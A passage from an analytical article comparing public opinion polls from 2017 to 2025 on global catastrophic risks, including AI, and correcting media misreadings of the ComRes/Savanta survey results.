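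Top-three shares also depend on one another, because they add up to 300 percentage points. The shares for weapons of mass destruction, political violence and population growth totalled 151 points in 2017 and 148 in 2018. If the list still had seven risks, the combined share of the other four (climate change, other environmental damage, epidemics and AI) rose by 3 points, but AI's own share could have risen or fallen.

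Comparisons within one country avoid the changing mix of countries. The share of people who thought the existing international system could make the decisions needed to address global risks rose by 10 percentage points in Brazil, 7 in Australia, China and South Africa, and 5 in India, and fell by 3 in the US. China was the only country where more people thought the world had become more secure (39%) than less secure (36%), which Savanta attributes almost entirely to millennials. In 2017, people who felt the world was more secure were unusually likely to agree about AI, so it would be interesting to know what the Chinese respondents thought of it in 2018.

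### Mistakes in the accounts of 2018

Several accounts of the survey contain errors, mostly because they confuse agreement with urgency. Free Malaysia Today's *Survey* (2018) reported that 91% of Russians thought weapons of mass destruction "were the greatest risk to global insecurity". But Savanta gives a figure of 93% of Russians for political violence, and two risks can't each be the greatest for more than 90% of people. Both figures appear to come from the rating question.

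Common Dreams made the same mistake with the pooled figures, writing that 88% of respondents listed political violence as "the number one global risk" while 85% listed weapons of mass destruction. On urgency, weapons ranked ahead of political violence, by 64% to 61%. VOA's *Survey* said only that people saw conflict and nuclear or chemical weapons as more pressing than climate change or population growth.

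Common Dreams also tied the sense of growing danger to Donald Trump's election. Respondents were comparing the present with two years earlier, which in April 2018 meant before the election. The share who felt less secure had been slightly higher in 2017, when the comparison was with the spring of 2015. The question didn't mention Trump, though some respondents no doubt had him in mind.

The reported number of countries also varies. Population Matters writes of nine countries but lists ten, and Savanta introduces its results as covering "all eight countries" but includes Russia among them. Savanta's inconsistency matters more because it leaves some doubt about which countries the pooled figures cover. If the 70% for population growth is an average of the original eight countries, none of the fall from 80% came from adding Russia and Sweden.

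Savanta and Population Matters also disagree about developing countries. Savanta reports that 89% of people there were worried about climate change and 86% about other environmental damage, compared with 81% and 80% in developed countries. Population Matters gives the same four numbers with the two risks swapped. Savanta is the pollster's own site, so it would normally be the better source. But in 2017, agreement was slightly higher for other environmental damage than for climate change, both overall and in Brazil, so the swapped version may be right.

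### The 2020 Novus poll

Novus did ask about AI in 2020. *Global Risk Society* (2020), an article in the Swedish online magazine Opulens, reports that majorities in all ten countries regarded AI as a potential global catastrophic risk. In 2017 ComRes had found majorities only in India, Brazil and South Africa.

This is weak evidence that concern was growing. A rise of 5 points in Germany and the US would have produced a majority in every original country, and a change in wording can easily have an effect that large. Novus used different answer labels, from "agree completely" to "completely disagree". It also interviewed people during the COVID-19 pandemic, which respondents in every country mentioned most often when describing the state of the world. The pandemic may have made other catastrophes seem more believable. Opulens gives no percentages for AI, so we cannot tell whether India was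 still ahead.

The 2020 ranking isn't directly comparable with the earlier one either. Novus added extreme poverty to the list, bringing it to eight risks, so a risk ranked at random would have reached the top three 37.5% of the time instead of 43%. Hansson reports that climate change was among the three most urgent risks in every country and population growth in none, but she doesn't give AI's position.

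### Polls that asked other questions

The poll with the definition of risk closest to ComRes's took place only weeks after the 2018 survey. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, and published the results as GovAI (2019). They also set the threshold for a global risk at 10% of the world's population, but they required a significant negative impact on those people, whereas ComRes asked only about events that could "affect" them.

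Zhang and Dafoe's AI entry was much broader than ComRes's. GovAI's *Appendix B* defines it as "intended or unintended consequences" of AI that cause widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment. That includes job losses and accidents with ordinary software, and doesn't require superhuman AI. They also asked separately how likely each risk was and how bad it would be. ComRes's rating question had left respondents to combine the two, so someone who thought an AI catastrophe would be terrible but very unlikely couldn't say so.

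Another of their questions, closer in subject to the ComRes entry, was about the long-run effects of machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical human. Among Americans, 12% expected the outcome to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, another 22% expected it to be bad on balance, and 26% expected it to be good or extremely good. In 2017, 46% of American respondents had agreed that superhuman AI could be a catastrophic risk. The two results are broadly consistent, since more people will accept that something could be catastrophic than will expect it to be.

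The 2019 World Risk Poll was much larger and covered the countries and people that ComRes's online surveys missed. Gallup interviewed 154,195 people in 142 countries, including people without internet access, and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) report in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* that opinion was divided, and that people in the West were generally more worried than those in the East. About 47% of North Americans expected AI to be mostly harmful, compared with 9% of people in China.

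ComRes had found no such difference between Chinese and American respondents in 2017. The questions probably measure different things, since opinion is unlikely to have moved that far apart in two years. A person can accept that superhuman AI might one day threaten humanity and still expect AI to do more good than harm in the next two decades, and this combination may have been common in China.

In Brazil, a habit of agreeing probably raised the 2017 figure for AI. The World Risk Poll largely avoided this problem by asking people to choose between help and harm. In Latin America, 49% expected mostly harm, almost the same as in North America. That figure isn't specific to Brazil, but it suggests that Brazilians weren't much more worried than Americans.

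In its *New Global Poll*, Ipsos asked directly about worry, surveying 20,107 adults online in 27 countries between 24 May and 7 June 2019. The countries included all ten from the foundation's 2018 survey. Of those surveyed, 41% said they were worried about the use of AI, about 48% wanted stricter regulation of companies' use of it, and about 40% wanted more restrictions on governments' use. These questions concerned AI as people already knew it, so the 41% isn't evidence of a fall from ComRes's 53%.

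Polling of the British public by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, comes closer than any of these polls to showing how people weigh AI against other dangers. Climate change was a top concern for 58%, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction for 42%, and pandemics for 37%. AI was well behind climate change and nuclear weapons. This matches the 2017 ranking in Britain, where 17% put AI in their top three. Rethink Priorities nevertheless concluded that AI risk was "not a wholly niche issue".

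### Changes over time and opinion in 2025

Pollsters have to repeat a question to find out whether concern about AI has grown, and one of the few repeated questions is about the need for caution rather than the risk of catastrophe. In 2017 the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, included a question on whether robots and AI "require careful management". Zhang and Dafoe put the same statement to Americans a year later, randomly varying whether it referred to AI, robots or both, and 82% agreed, as they report in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*.

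About five years later, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, in *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, found that 91% of respondents across Europe and the United States agreed. The American figure had risen by 8% since 2018, and more people on both continents said they "totally agree". Because the question stayed the same, this is better evidence of a trend than any comparison with the ComRes polls. But the opinion is fairly mild, since someone who expects AI to be enormously beneficial can also want it managed carefully.

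By 2025 many poll respondents were using AI themselves. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries in spring 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. The poll covered every country from the 2017 ComRes poll except China. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

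Americans were among the most worried, with 50% saying they were more concerned than excited, whereas in 2017 they and the Germans had been the least likely to agree that AI could be a catastrophic risk. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since the later poll asked about AI in people's lives and the 2017 survey asked about a superhuman AI that might threaten humanity. The release of ChatGPT probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because North Americans had already been among the most pessimistic in the World Risk Poll of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.
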